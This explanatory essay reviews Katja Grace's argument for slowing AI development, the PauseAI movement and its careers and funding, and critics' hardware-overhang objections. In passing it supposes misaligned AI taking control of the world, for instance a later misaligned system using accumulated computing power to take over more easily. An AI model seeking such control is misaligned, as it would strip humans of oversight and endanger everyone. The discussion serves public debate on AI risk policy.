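# Slowing down AI as a cause and a career: Katja Grace's 2022 argument, the advocates who followed, and their critics

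## Katja Grace's argument for considering a slowdown

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence believe that a sufficiently capable system could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the world. For years, most of those who took this risk seriously worked on how to build such a system safely. They could also have tried to slow AI development, so that less was built or it was built later. In December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace published an essay arguing that her colleagues had dismissed slowing down without much thought. From 2023, campaigners such as Holly Elmore and the group PauseAI took a stronger version of the case to the public.

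Grace is co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*, and the project produced the largest surveys of what AI researchers expect. In Hear This Idea's interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she says the project has also studied how fast cotton gins improved, as evidence on whether technologies tend to advance in jumps.

In the same interview, Grace gives the basic argument for extinction risk. Very capable AI will probably have goals, meaning that it will try to bring about particular outcomes. Those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and a very capable agent pursuing bad goals could do enormous harm. Grace has doubts about each step, which she sets out in a long piece. She is most hopeful about the goals, since systems that learn from many examples tend to pick up subtle things that nobody could have written down. She is still worried,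 and many others share her concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from experts and public figures, puts the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

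People with this worry naturally worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, rather than on opposing AI progress. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists some of the motives she had come across for not opposing it. People hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to lengthen their own lives. They disliked sounding like Luddites or getting in the way of other people's work, and they found the project of building minds fascinating. The phrase "slow down AI" also made some of them think of sabotage.

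They had arguments too, and she credits three to the blogger Scott Alexander:

- A safety movement would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and more reckless developers would get there first. This is an argument from race dynamics, the pressure on each company or country to go faster because others might win.
- Escaping such a race would take coordination with the whole world, including large and frightening countries that are hard to talk to.
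- Many AI researchers are friends of the safety community, and their goodwill helps to keep safety on the agenda inside the companies. Agitating against their work would be "defecting" on them.

Grace had collected more objections in conversation. Some people thought that a delay would only postpone death by a few years, or that hardly anyone could be persuaded of the danger. Others asked whether she meant that powerful AI should never be built. Some held that fast progress is safer, or that advanced AI would reduce existential risk from other sources by more than it adds. Others doubted that regulators understood the technology well enough to help, or thought that particular tactics, such as refusing to do AI research, do more harm than good.

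### What she proposed

Grace uses "slowing down" broadly. The term includes slower AI progress in general, as would happen if funding fell, and a shift from riskier work to safer work, for instance away from very large models that nobody understands well. It also includes halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean halting permanently.

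Grace has no strong view that any particular intervention is a good idea. Her first guess is that slowing AI down is "probably" a good idea, but she firmly concludes only that people who fear AI should think hard before dismissing the option. She objects most to a double standard. The same people who would try to design a safe superhuman machine before anyone else builds a dangerous one regarded persuading people not to build it as hopelessly ambitious. That complaint is hard to answer, but it justifies only considering a slowdown, and the case for pursuing one has to rest on the particular arguments.

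### Restraint, coordination and delay

Grace first argues from history that the world often declines to pursue very valuable technologies, although she thinks people treat technological development as inevitable. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement, and a person in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies. Early researchers on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) organised a moratorium on their own experiments.

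The DNA case holds up, with a qualification. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with graded precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. By 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made with the technique. The field had restrained itself before any disaster, and the world still got the benefits. But the halt itself lasted less than a year, and it applied to a small profession funded largely by public grants, whereas the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) have investors and paying customers.

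Grace also argues that valuable technologies can be neglected for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If economic forces were as strong as people assume, somebody would have tried sooner. This is good evidence against the idea that a technology must arrive on any given schedule. It is weaker evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which she cites, because the conjecture holds only that every important capability gets developed eventually so long as research continues, even if that takes decades.

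Grace argues that most coordination looks nothing like the world government or heroic treaty people imagine. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because they know it is a bad idea. People don't wear Victorian clothes to the office, though many find them handsome, because social norms discourage it. If advanced AI is bad even for whoever builds it, good information might achieve most of the coordination needed, and norms or similar local laws could achieve much of the rest. She adds that "we" usually means the United States or the AI safety community, which leads people to overlook options. For example, if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both countries do so.

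The sand comparison is imperfect, however. Eating sand is unpleasant immediately, but AI's builders make a lot of money for years before any catastrophe, and they may disagree about whether one is coming. Grace grants that the harms may arrive late and that some people have unusual values, so she relies on norms as well as information.

She is more impatient with the charge of betrayal. She argues that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, that many of them share the worry, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else. If companies would retaliate against people who ask for caution, she writes, the honest description is "we might get punished", which is a practical risk and no reason for guilt. She cited the median researcher's estimate at the time of a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports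 a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, unchanged since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of its 2023 survey again gives 5%, with 10% on one version of the question. Answers varied widely. The journal report on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and, in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summed up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

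Researchers who fear a catastrophe do not necessarily want a slowdown. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers in the 2023 survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion may have shifted since. More than half of the researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is better evidence on the charge of betrayal, because it was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, but their statement makes it difficult to see a request for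 caution as an attack on the people who do the work.

Grace thinks a delay would be worth having even if it lasted only a couple of years. Each year gives safety researchers more time, and some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful with it. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020, so one year of delay might win support for several more. She also doubts that the delay would be only a year or two, since regulation or public distaste often holds things back for much longer. She is responding to the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who argued that computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so if the leading developers hold back, others will reach the same point soon afterwards.

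Grace also thinks regulators could slow AI without understanding it. There are many more ways for a thing to work badly than to work well, and ignorant rules routinely delay whole industries unintentionally. This is plausible for the first of her meanings, less progress overall. It is much weaker for the others, because stopping the dangerous work and sparing the rest requires somebody to know which is which. A clumsy rule might also fall hardest on the companies that obey it, which is Alexander's first objection.

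Grace does not try to settle one group of objections. Going fast now might prevent sudden leaps in progress later, or safety research might work best on nearly dangerous systems, so that any delay should come late. She thinks these considerations "could basically all go either way". They include the disputed idea of hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and causes a jump afterwards. Whether her "probably" is right depends a good deal on that dispute.

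### Is AI an arms race?

Alexander's first objection assumes that AI is an arms race. Grace tests this assumption with three small games in which two players choose whether to build, and building costs one unit.

In the plain arms race a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race" any building at all destroys everything, and both players lose ten. The "safety-or-suicide race" lies between them: if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and if the world survives, a lone builder takes the other's ten units as before. The payoffs to one player, averaged over the chances, come out like this:

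| | Arms race (no chance of doom) | Safety-or-suicide race (50%) | Suicide race (certain doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoners' dilemma people usually have in mind. In the suicide race, building never makes a player better off, so having a rival is no reason to build. With a 50% chance of doom, the best choice is to copy the other player, because building gives −1 rather than 0 if the other player doesn't build, but −6 rather than −10 if they do.

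Grace stops at these cases and notes that very low odds of doom produce the arms race and very high odds produce the suicide race. Her rules also allow exact thresholds to be calculated, though the following calculation is not hers. If *p* is the chance of doom, building against a player who abstains has an expected score of 9 − 20*p*, which is better than the 0 for abstaining when *p* is below 0.45. Building against a player who builds has an expected score of −1 − 10*p*, which is better than the −10 for abstaining when *p* is below 0.9. So a player should always build when *p* is below 45% and never build when it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, each player should do whatever the other does.

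In that range, a player's best choice depends on how much they trust the other not to build. A player should build if they think the chance that the other will build is greater than 2 − 0.9/*p*. This threshold is 20% for *p* = 0.5, 50% for *p* = 0.6, and about 88% for *p* = 0.8.

This gives some support to both Grace and her critics. Over a large range of risks, two players who both abstain have no reason to start building, so the situation doesn't by itself force a race. But if building has an even chance of killing everyone, a one-in-five chance that the other side will build is enough to make building the better bet. Anyone who accepts the median researcher's 5% estimate of the risk is also well below the 45% threshold, in the range where the game is a plain arms race.

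But all the numbers are invented, as Grace points out, and the results depend heavily on one of them. A player loses ten units from extinction, the same as from losing to the rival. If extinction were instead ten times as bad as losing, the lower line would fall from 45% to about 8%, and with a 50% chance of doom a player should build only if more than 92% sure that the other will. With a 10% chance of doom the figure is again 20%. The upper line stays at 90% however bad extinction is, because in the game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If in reality a second project does add to it, or makes both sides cut corners, the case for joining in is weaker. The real disagreement seems to be over how much worse extinction is than defeat, how far the other side can be trusted, and whether one more racer makes things worse.

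### The spreadsheet and the wooden horse

In response to the games, Grace's friends argued that racing could still make sense even if it will probably end in death, because the whole future is at stake in the few worlds that survive and the other side might use its victory foolishly or cruelly. She built a spreadsheet to test this argument. In its main model, each player divides effort between safety and capabilities, and more work on capabilities raises the chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A player's total safety is that player's own safety work plus a fraction of the rival's. The result is a mixture of outcomes, from utopia to doom, that depends on whether the AGI is safe and who won.

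In one of Grace's models, a player in an AI race should put everything into safety and lose, even though the assumptions seem to favor racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of "lock-in", where somebody uses the technology to fix mediocre values in place permanently. The rival puts everything into capabilities, and its victory would be slightly worse than the player's, with a 5% chance of spoiling things even if the AGI is aligned. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival.

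By a rough hand calculation, going all out for safety is a good trade. If utopia counts as 1, doom as 0, and any outcome Grace leaves open as utopia, then winning without safety is worth about 0.86, and a win by the rival with full safety about 0.95. Going all out for safety gives up a 50% chance of an unsafe victory in exchange for a 50% chance that the rival's victory is safe.

The trade is good on Grace's assumptions, which require the rival to use half of the safety research, effort on safety to produce safety, and the rival's utopia to be nearly as good as one's own. By the same rough calculation, the advantage disappears if the rival's chance of spoiling an aligned outcome rises from 5% to about 13%. Someone who expects a hostile government to ignore the research, or to build a lasting tyranny with well-aligned machines, has no reason to accept the result. Grace says that her models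 probably aren't very good, but they are good enough for her purpose, which is only to show that the right speed depends on many uncertain quantities and that intuition is a poor guide to it.

Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), where she answers what was by then the obvious objection, that companies and countries are racing and say so. She argues that what people are doing can differ from what it is in their interest to do, just as chess champions may play fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. Her main image is of several cities, each trying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. People use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Grace argues that both justifications require the incentives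 to be those of a race, which cannot be established just by observing that people are hurrying.

The essay has no new model or data, but it clears up a confusion that the 2022 post left unresolved. Its argument is strongest when the danger is very high. At moderate levels of danger in Grace's own games, however, other players' behaviour affects the incentive. If one player is going to build, building becomes the better choice for the other, even if the first was foolish to start.

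That makes assurance the practical question, and Grace took it up five days later. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) asks what would stop Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic from arranging a mutual pause if they wanted one. They are rich, clever and well connected, and in her view they have hardly tried. She leaves them to work out how to check on one another, which, judging by the games, would be the difficult part. By October 2026 leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

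## The case for public advocacy, and the jobs it offers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023, three months after Grace's essay. It asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The developers did not stop, but the letter drew in people who had never worked on AI. One was Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who was then at a think tank. She had been hearing about AI risk for ten years through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible.

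In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore says that people in AI safety had always avoided the public because ordinary people didn't understand the problem and politicians would think they were crazy. Polls taken after the letter showed strong support for regulation, which seemed to remove that reason. She expected her colleagues to start campaigning, but they were less keen than she had hoped, so she organised a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco herself and began setting up PauseAI US.

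Joep Meindertsma had started a little earlier in the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI is now an international federation. Meindertsma chairs its board, and Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, is chief executive. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation.

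### Elmore's case for the outside game

People working on AI safety had relied almost entirely on the inside game, working within the companies and governments they hoped to change, rather than the outside game, putting pressure on them from outside. In September 2023, Elmore argued that this had made sense while most people regarded AI risk as science fiction, but no longer did after ChatGPT.

Elmore's model was animal welfare, where she had worked before. The Humane League negotiates welfare promises with meat companies and also protests against them. A more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, might break into the farms at night and film inside. A company that fears a break-in has a reason to settle with the negotiators. Elmore expected something similar in AI. The Alignment Research Center, which tested frontier models, depended on the companies for access to them. With enough public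 anger, she thought, the companies might beg for the tests. Demands for a complete halt would also shift the Overton window, the range of proposals that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss, and so make lesser rules look moderate.

She also thought the inside game did harm when nobody played the outside game. On The Inside View, she compared the situation to climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties. Outsiders who see safety researchers working for AI companies may reasonably conclude that the danger is small or that the researchers are insincere.

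Elmore's broadest aim is to shift the burden of proof, so that companies have to show a system is safe before they go ahead. At present, critics have to show that it is dangerous before anyone stops it. She would welcome even the delays that paperwork causes, which people usually count against regulation. US federal agencies, for example, take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment. Grace had made much the same point about clumsy rules.

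Elmore uses "pause" to mean a global, indefinite halt to frontier model development until it is safe to proceed, which is far more than the letter's six months. She chose the demand partly because it is short. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. She thinks "Pause AI" is hard to misread in a harmful way.

The word "pause" has been easier to reinterpret than she hoped. By early 2024 she was complaining to The Inside View that Scott Alexander had sorted pauses into several kinds, and that people kept asking her why she didn't want a "surgical" one, timed for when it would do the most good. She replied that nobody can pick that moment, and that trying to would be like planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is. She also objects to waiting for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that rouses the public. She argues that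 movements that look spontaneous usually had organisers and a network ready beforehand, and that the first warning might be the catastrophe itself.

This is a good argument for starting to campaign early. It is less useful for deciding when a pause should begin, because people can campaign now for a rule that takes effect once systems reach some level of capability. Somebody would then have to choose that level and measure whether systems had reached it.

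Elmore also argued that advocacy takes nothing away from technical research, because it draws on different people, such as herself. It is cheap, since letters and protests need effort more than money, and it can start without a finished policy because legislators will rewrite any draft they receive. She worried most that AI risk would become a partisan issue. If Donald Trump endorsed "Pause AI", for example, his opponents might turn against it overnight. But she expected AI to become political whether or not anyone campaigned, and thought a broad coalition was the best protection. Grace also supports involving the public, and one of the headings in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) is "Getting the public involved is not very dangerous".

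### The politician who agrees and does nothing

PauseAI has a more precise account of how public concern turns into policy. Da Rui and Fournes explained it in mid-2026, using the example of an imagined member of the European Parliament, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

Suppose an expert from ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, gives a legislator an excellent briefing, and she more or less believes it. Acting on it would use up political capital, antagonize an industry her government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. She tells herself that if the matter were really important, her voters would be writing to her about it. They aren't, so she turns back to the things they do write about. Now suppose that before the same briefing she had received six months of steady messages from constituents who will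 remember the issue at the next election. She could then act on the briefing and defend herself to her colleagues.

She lacked a constituency, meaning voters who care about an issue, are organised, and are visible to politicians. The quality of their letters hardly matters, since the expert supplies the argument and the letters only have to show that people care enough to write. Drawing on Fournes's years in finance, da Rui and Fournes observe that a fund manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone does not. Politicians face a similar risk when they take up an unusual cause, and a visible movement means they are not acting alone.

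There is some evidence that such politicians exist. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. An Australian volunteer recalled a parliamentary staffer claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that most Australians were worried about it. These cases show that politicians give the lack of public pressure as a reason for doing nothing, but not that they would act if the pressure came.

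Public pressure isn't always necessary. One reader pointed out that the US government banned Anthropic's Fable model in 2026 without any visible public campaign. Fournes concedes in *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* and other posts that governments sometimes act without public pressure. But he doubts that they would agree to a lasting international pause without it, because a pause goes against both a powerful industry and their own wish for supremacy. He also says that a measure one executive can impose overnight is one that another can reverse.

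PauseAI's goal is a binding treaty, and it thinks a treaty needs five things:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action before the moment passes.

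PauseAI claims to supply the first, third and fifth, and leaves the others mainly to experts and policy organisations. Local groups naturally produce the first, but its claim to supply the third is much larger. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia in mid-2026 and leaves the United States to PauseAI US, so it was missing from the two countries that matter most. It answers that some government has to convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and that others must want to come. That could matter a great deal if the American and Chinese governments were already inclined to talk, but much less otherwise.

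The fifth condition was tested within months. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and interest in AI risk surged. Fournes urged everyone in AI safety to drop their other work for a few days and contact journalists and lawmakers, preferably through existing groups. "We are capacity constrained and need your help," he wrote. PauseAI had been preparing for such an opportunity, but when it came, the group expected its money to last only about three more months.

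PauseAI explains its place among other organisations using a scheme from the American social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who believed that a lasting movement needs people in four roles at once.

| Moyer's role | What people in it do | PauseAI's examples in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and make concern about it normal | Science communicators such as Rob Miles; scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio |
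| Change agent | Organise citizens and win over the majority | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

PauseAI says it protests to show how large and serious its constituency is, and it refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster violence. Many people would nonetheless put it among the rebels because it holds protests. Da Rui and Fournes call Moyer's scheme a heuristic and "not a law", which seems right, since it is a helpful way to divide up the work but not evidence that the work succeeds.

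### What the work consists of

Most people who do this work do it unpaid, in their spare time. PauseAI US, which has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, asks the volunteers who lead them for 5 to 10 hours a week. They build relationships with other activist groups and the local press, and join national campaigns for particular policies. Applicants should know something about AI governance, but students with a few months of campus organising are as welcome as veteran campaigners. There is also a summer volunteer internship with regular training. The PauseAI US programme for early 2025 had a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events in the half-year, so an ordinary week is more likely to involve emails and planning than a demonstration.

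Volunteer lobbyists write to their representatives to ask for a meeting. The Australian volunteer spent about six hours on a first cold email and describes the first meeting as "woeful". New volunteers there now get sample emails, and an experienced colleague will come to the first meeting or talk it over afterwards. One of the chapter's founding directors, a maths teacher with no political connections, thinks the work is moving some politicians, but "way too gradually".

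A national chapter leader in PauseAI mostly supports other organisers. In Germany, when somebody wants to start a local group, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with them, travels to their city and helps with the flyers. The group then joins a monthly call, and the chapter tries to keep the group going if its leader moves away. Chapter leaders also deal with the press and lawmakers, though they pass important media requests to the international body's communications director. Each chapter adopts PauseAI's core values, message and code of conduct, and uses the name under a licence that the international body can revoke. Chapters decide almost everything else themselves.

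The paid organisers at newer American groups do similar work full-time. Humans in Control's *State Organizer* in New Hampshire starts with no volunteers and has to recruit them, train local leaders, run town halls, house meetings and canvassing shifts, and track how many people come back. Its *Distributed Organizing Manager* does this remotely for volunteers across the country, starting by building a dependable path from signing up to a first action, then a second, and then some responsibility. Communications staff need rather different skills. The group's *Communications Director* needed media contacts across the political spectrum and experience testing messages.

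Directors spend much of their time on money and administration. When Elmore founded PauseAI US, she had to register two legal entities, which can take more than a year and a half. Until that was done, she relied on the charitable status of another organisation, Manifund, to apply for grants. She later hired an operations manager so she could concentrate on strategy and fundraising.

People usually enter PauseAI by volunteering, and its training conference, PauseCon, has become one of the main routes in. At the first, in June 2025, dozens of volunteers learned about organising and AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended the second, in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter. In January 2026, one software developer watched a talk from the first conference. He then joined PauseAI's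 online community, went to Brussels, and left his job in March to volunteer full-time. Fournes took a longer route. After about ten years in deep learning, he spent six months considering where he could do the most good, then worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly building PauseAI France, before becoming chief executive.

The best-paid jobs are easier to enter for people who have worked on other political campaigns. Humans in Control wanted its founding organiser, the *Grassroots Engagement Director*, to have at least three years of successful campaigning and a record of building from nothing to more than 1,000 active volunteers. A new American group that advertised for an *Organizing Director* in 2026 asked for ten years of organising experience, but only "a willingness to learn" about AI policy. AI researchers who want to change careers therefore have less of an advantage than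 they might expect.

### Pay and funding

PauseAI has very little money. PauseAI (2024) advertised for its first employee, an organising director, when it already had more than 100 registered volunteers, some of them full-time. In late 2025, PauseAI announced in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* that its organising director was leaving. That December it appealed for €21,000 to pay ten volunteer stipends for 2026, or about €2,100 each.

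PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026, across more than 15 countries, and da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026. They described three possible budgets. With $300,000 a year, PauseAI could keep its executive team and hold two PauseCons. With $1 million, it could also hire two regional organisers and directors for operations, policy and fundraising, and start chapters in Asia. With $3.5 million, it could employ five regional organisers, senior public affairs staff and a content team, and pay for advertising campaigns. Fournes, who is asking for the money, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years, but nobody has tested this forecast.

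The national chapters carry a separate risk, because PauseAI now expects them to raise their own funds. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. PauseAI UK was in a weaker position. Its leader, Joseph Miller, put the cost of all its staff and activities at about £100,000 a year. The international body had paid for everything but could do so only until the end of June 2026, and he had no funding arranged after that. One reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether he therefore had a month to find £25,000. PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026: Elmore, Felix de Simone and a development director, Alvaro Cuba.

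PauseAI did not close in October. A large donation over the summer was expected to fund the paid team for about two more months, until roughly December. Fournes said that if the money ran out, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that in early November the French chapter was calling a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one. But that chapter supports itself, so the march is little evidence of the central team's finances. PauseAI does not appear to have announced a financial rescue or a closure.

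Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that, by mid-October, political committees that favour AI safety had become "a major funding force" in the American midterm elections. Several new campaign groups were also offering professional salaries.

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. The group wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential election, and eventually to win a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Its staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams, mainly in states that vote early in the primaries. It talks about jobs, data centres and child safety as well as catastrophe. Its model depends mainly on volunteers staying and taking on responsibility, and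 the group says it is too early to know whether they will.

Irreplaceable, in New York, is closer to the populist left. It organised a national walkout on 20 October 2026 under the demand "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Humans in Control, trade unionists and climate groups among the partners. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered the San Francisco rally. Irreplaceable was not actively hiring in August, though it invited people to send a résumé. The unnamed group that wanted an organising director was probably Irreplaceable, because it described its mission in almost the same words.

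Other salaries come from Guardrails Action's *Senior Organizer*, Humans First's *Campaign and Strategy Director* and three advertisements by unnamed left-of-centre groups: *Michigan Organizer*, *Michigan Lead Organizer* and *Executive Director*. Some of these posts will have closed by now, so the figures are a better guide to pay than to current openings.

| Employer | Post | Advertised pay per year |
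|---|---|---|
| Humans in Control | State organiser, New Hampshire | $60,000–90,000 |
| Humans in Control | Distributed organising manager, remote | $65,000–80,000 |
| Unnamed group | Michigan organiser | $90,000 |
| Unnamed group | Michigan lead organiser | $120,000 |
| Guardrails Action | Senior organiser, remote | $140,000–150,000 (the advertisement has "monthly", evidently a slip) |
| Unnamed, probably Irreplaceable | Organising director | $150,000–175,000 |
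| Humans First | Campaign and strategy director, Washington | $160,000–400,000 |
| Unnamed group | Executive director | $250,000–300,000 |

The top of that last salary range equals the entire annual budget PauseAI thinks it could survive on. The groups that pay better are very new, however, and not all of them share PauseAI's goals. Someone who specifically wants a treaty to halt frontier AI may find that the employer with the closest aims is the least able to pay.

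Advocacy may also hurt a person's reputation. Fournes accepts that it may have lower status than research, and says scientists such as Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. That matters to anyone who hopes to move later into a research institute or a government office. It mattered less to the software developer who left his job in March. He had considered finding well-paid work and donating part of his salary instead, but doubted he would find any because AI was replacing software developers.

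## Would slowing AI make it safer? Overhang and rivals

Volunteers and paid campaigners assume that slowing AI down would make it safer. Some researchers who share their fears think that even the slowdown the campaigners ask for could make things worse.

Replying to Grace's 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave two reasons a slowdown might not make AI safer. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while developers held back, so a misaligned system built later could use them to take over more easily. Shah also shared Alexander's worry that a slowdown would mostly hold back the more careful companies. Public pressure might lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, which have safety teams, but not on companies that scoff at the idea and say they only make powerful tools.

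### How much would build up during a pause

Hardware overhang matters because it could make AI progress sudden. Scott Alexander explains in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that people can test and correct AI systems that improve a little at a time, but not if a pause saves up progress and releases it all at once. Nora Belrose makes the argument at length in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Most proposals for a pause, including PauseAI's, covered the training of models but not chip research, because games, science and business use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years. Governments could lift the limit gradually, but Belrose doubts they would do so carefully.

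The size of the jump depends on growth rates and on what the pause forbids. The illustration below uses two growth rates based on published estimates. For chips, it uses Belrose's doubling time, which implies growth of about 1.3 times a year. The rate for training methods comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, for which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying these gains gives annual growth of about 1.9 times, assuming that they combine fully and also hold for very large models.

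Suppose the largest training run has a fixed budget and a starting power of 1. "Effective" power is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The limit ends after two years.

| Rule during the two years | Effective power just before the limit ends | Just after | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.2 | 6.2 | None |
| Size of runs may rise 20% a year | 5.1 | 6.2 | 1.2 times |
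| Size of runs frozen, better methods allowed | 3.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 times |
| No frontier training at all | 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 times |

A freeze on the size of training runs is fairly mild on these numbers. Methods keep improving during the freeze, so developers end up only about seven months behind where they would have been, and they catch up in one step. After a complete halt to frontier training, which is closer to what PauseAI wants, they have the full two years to make up. If developers would otherwise have doubled their budgets every year, the jump would be about 7-fold after the freeze and 25-fold after the halt.

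The rising cap looks much safer mostly because it delays progress by only about two and a half months. In this simple model, the jump when a limit expires is always exactly as big as the delay, however gradually the limit rose beforehand. A schedule therefore helps only if it continues past the two years, so that developers close the gap over several more years.

Elmore disputes the assumed growth rates. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she calls the objection "pretty overblown" because it assumes that everyone would keep working at the same speed with nothing to work on. AI data centres are the main customers for these chips, and demand from films and games could not replace theirs. Manufacturers would make fewer chips, engineers would find other jobs, and some AI companies would lose their funding. If chips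 improved at half the usual rate, the freeze in the example would end with a jump of only 1.3 times. This reply works best for a long pause with no end date. Manufacturers who expected the limit to end in two years would have good reason to keep developing chips, and perhaps to stockpile them.

She takes overhang from better training methods more seriously. In September 2023 she named it as the one major harm that a pause might do, since methods are harder to regulate than chips. Developers might improve their methods for years on small runs, then apply them to a much larger run and get something far more capable than anybody expected. She thought it conceivable that this would make a pause too dangerous, though on balance she expected the extra time for alignment research to outweigh the risk. To reduce that risk, she proposed tighter control of chip production, a better understanding of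 training, and scheduled increases in permitted computing power, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla had called a "moving bright line".

### Faster progress in training methods

Language models are first pretrained to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The evaluation group METR analysed the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

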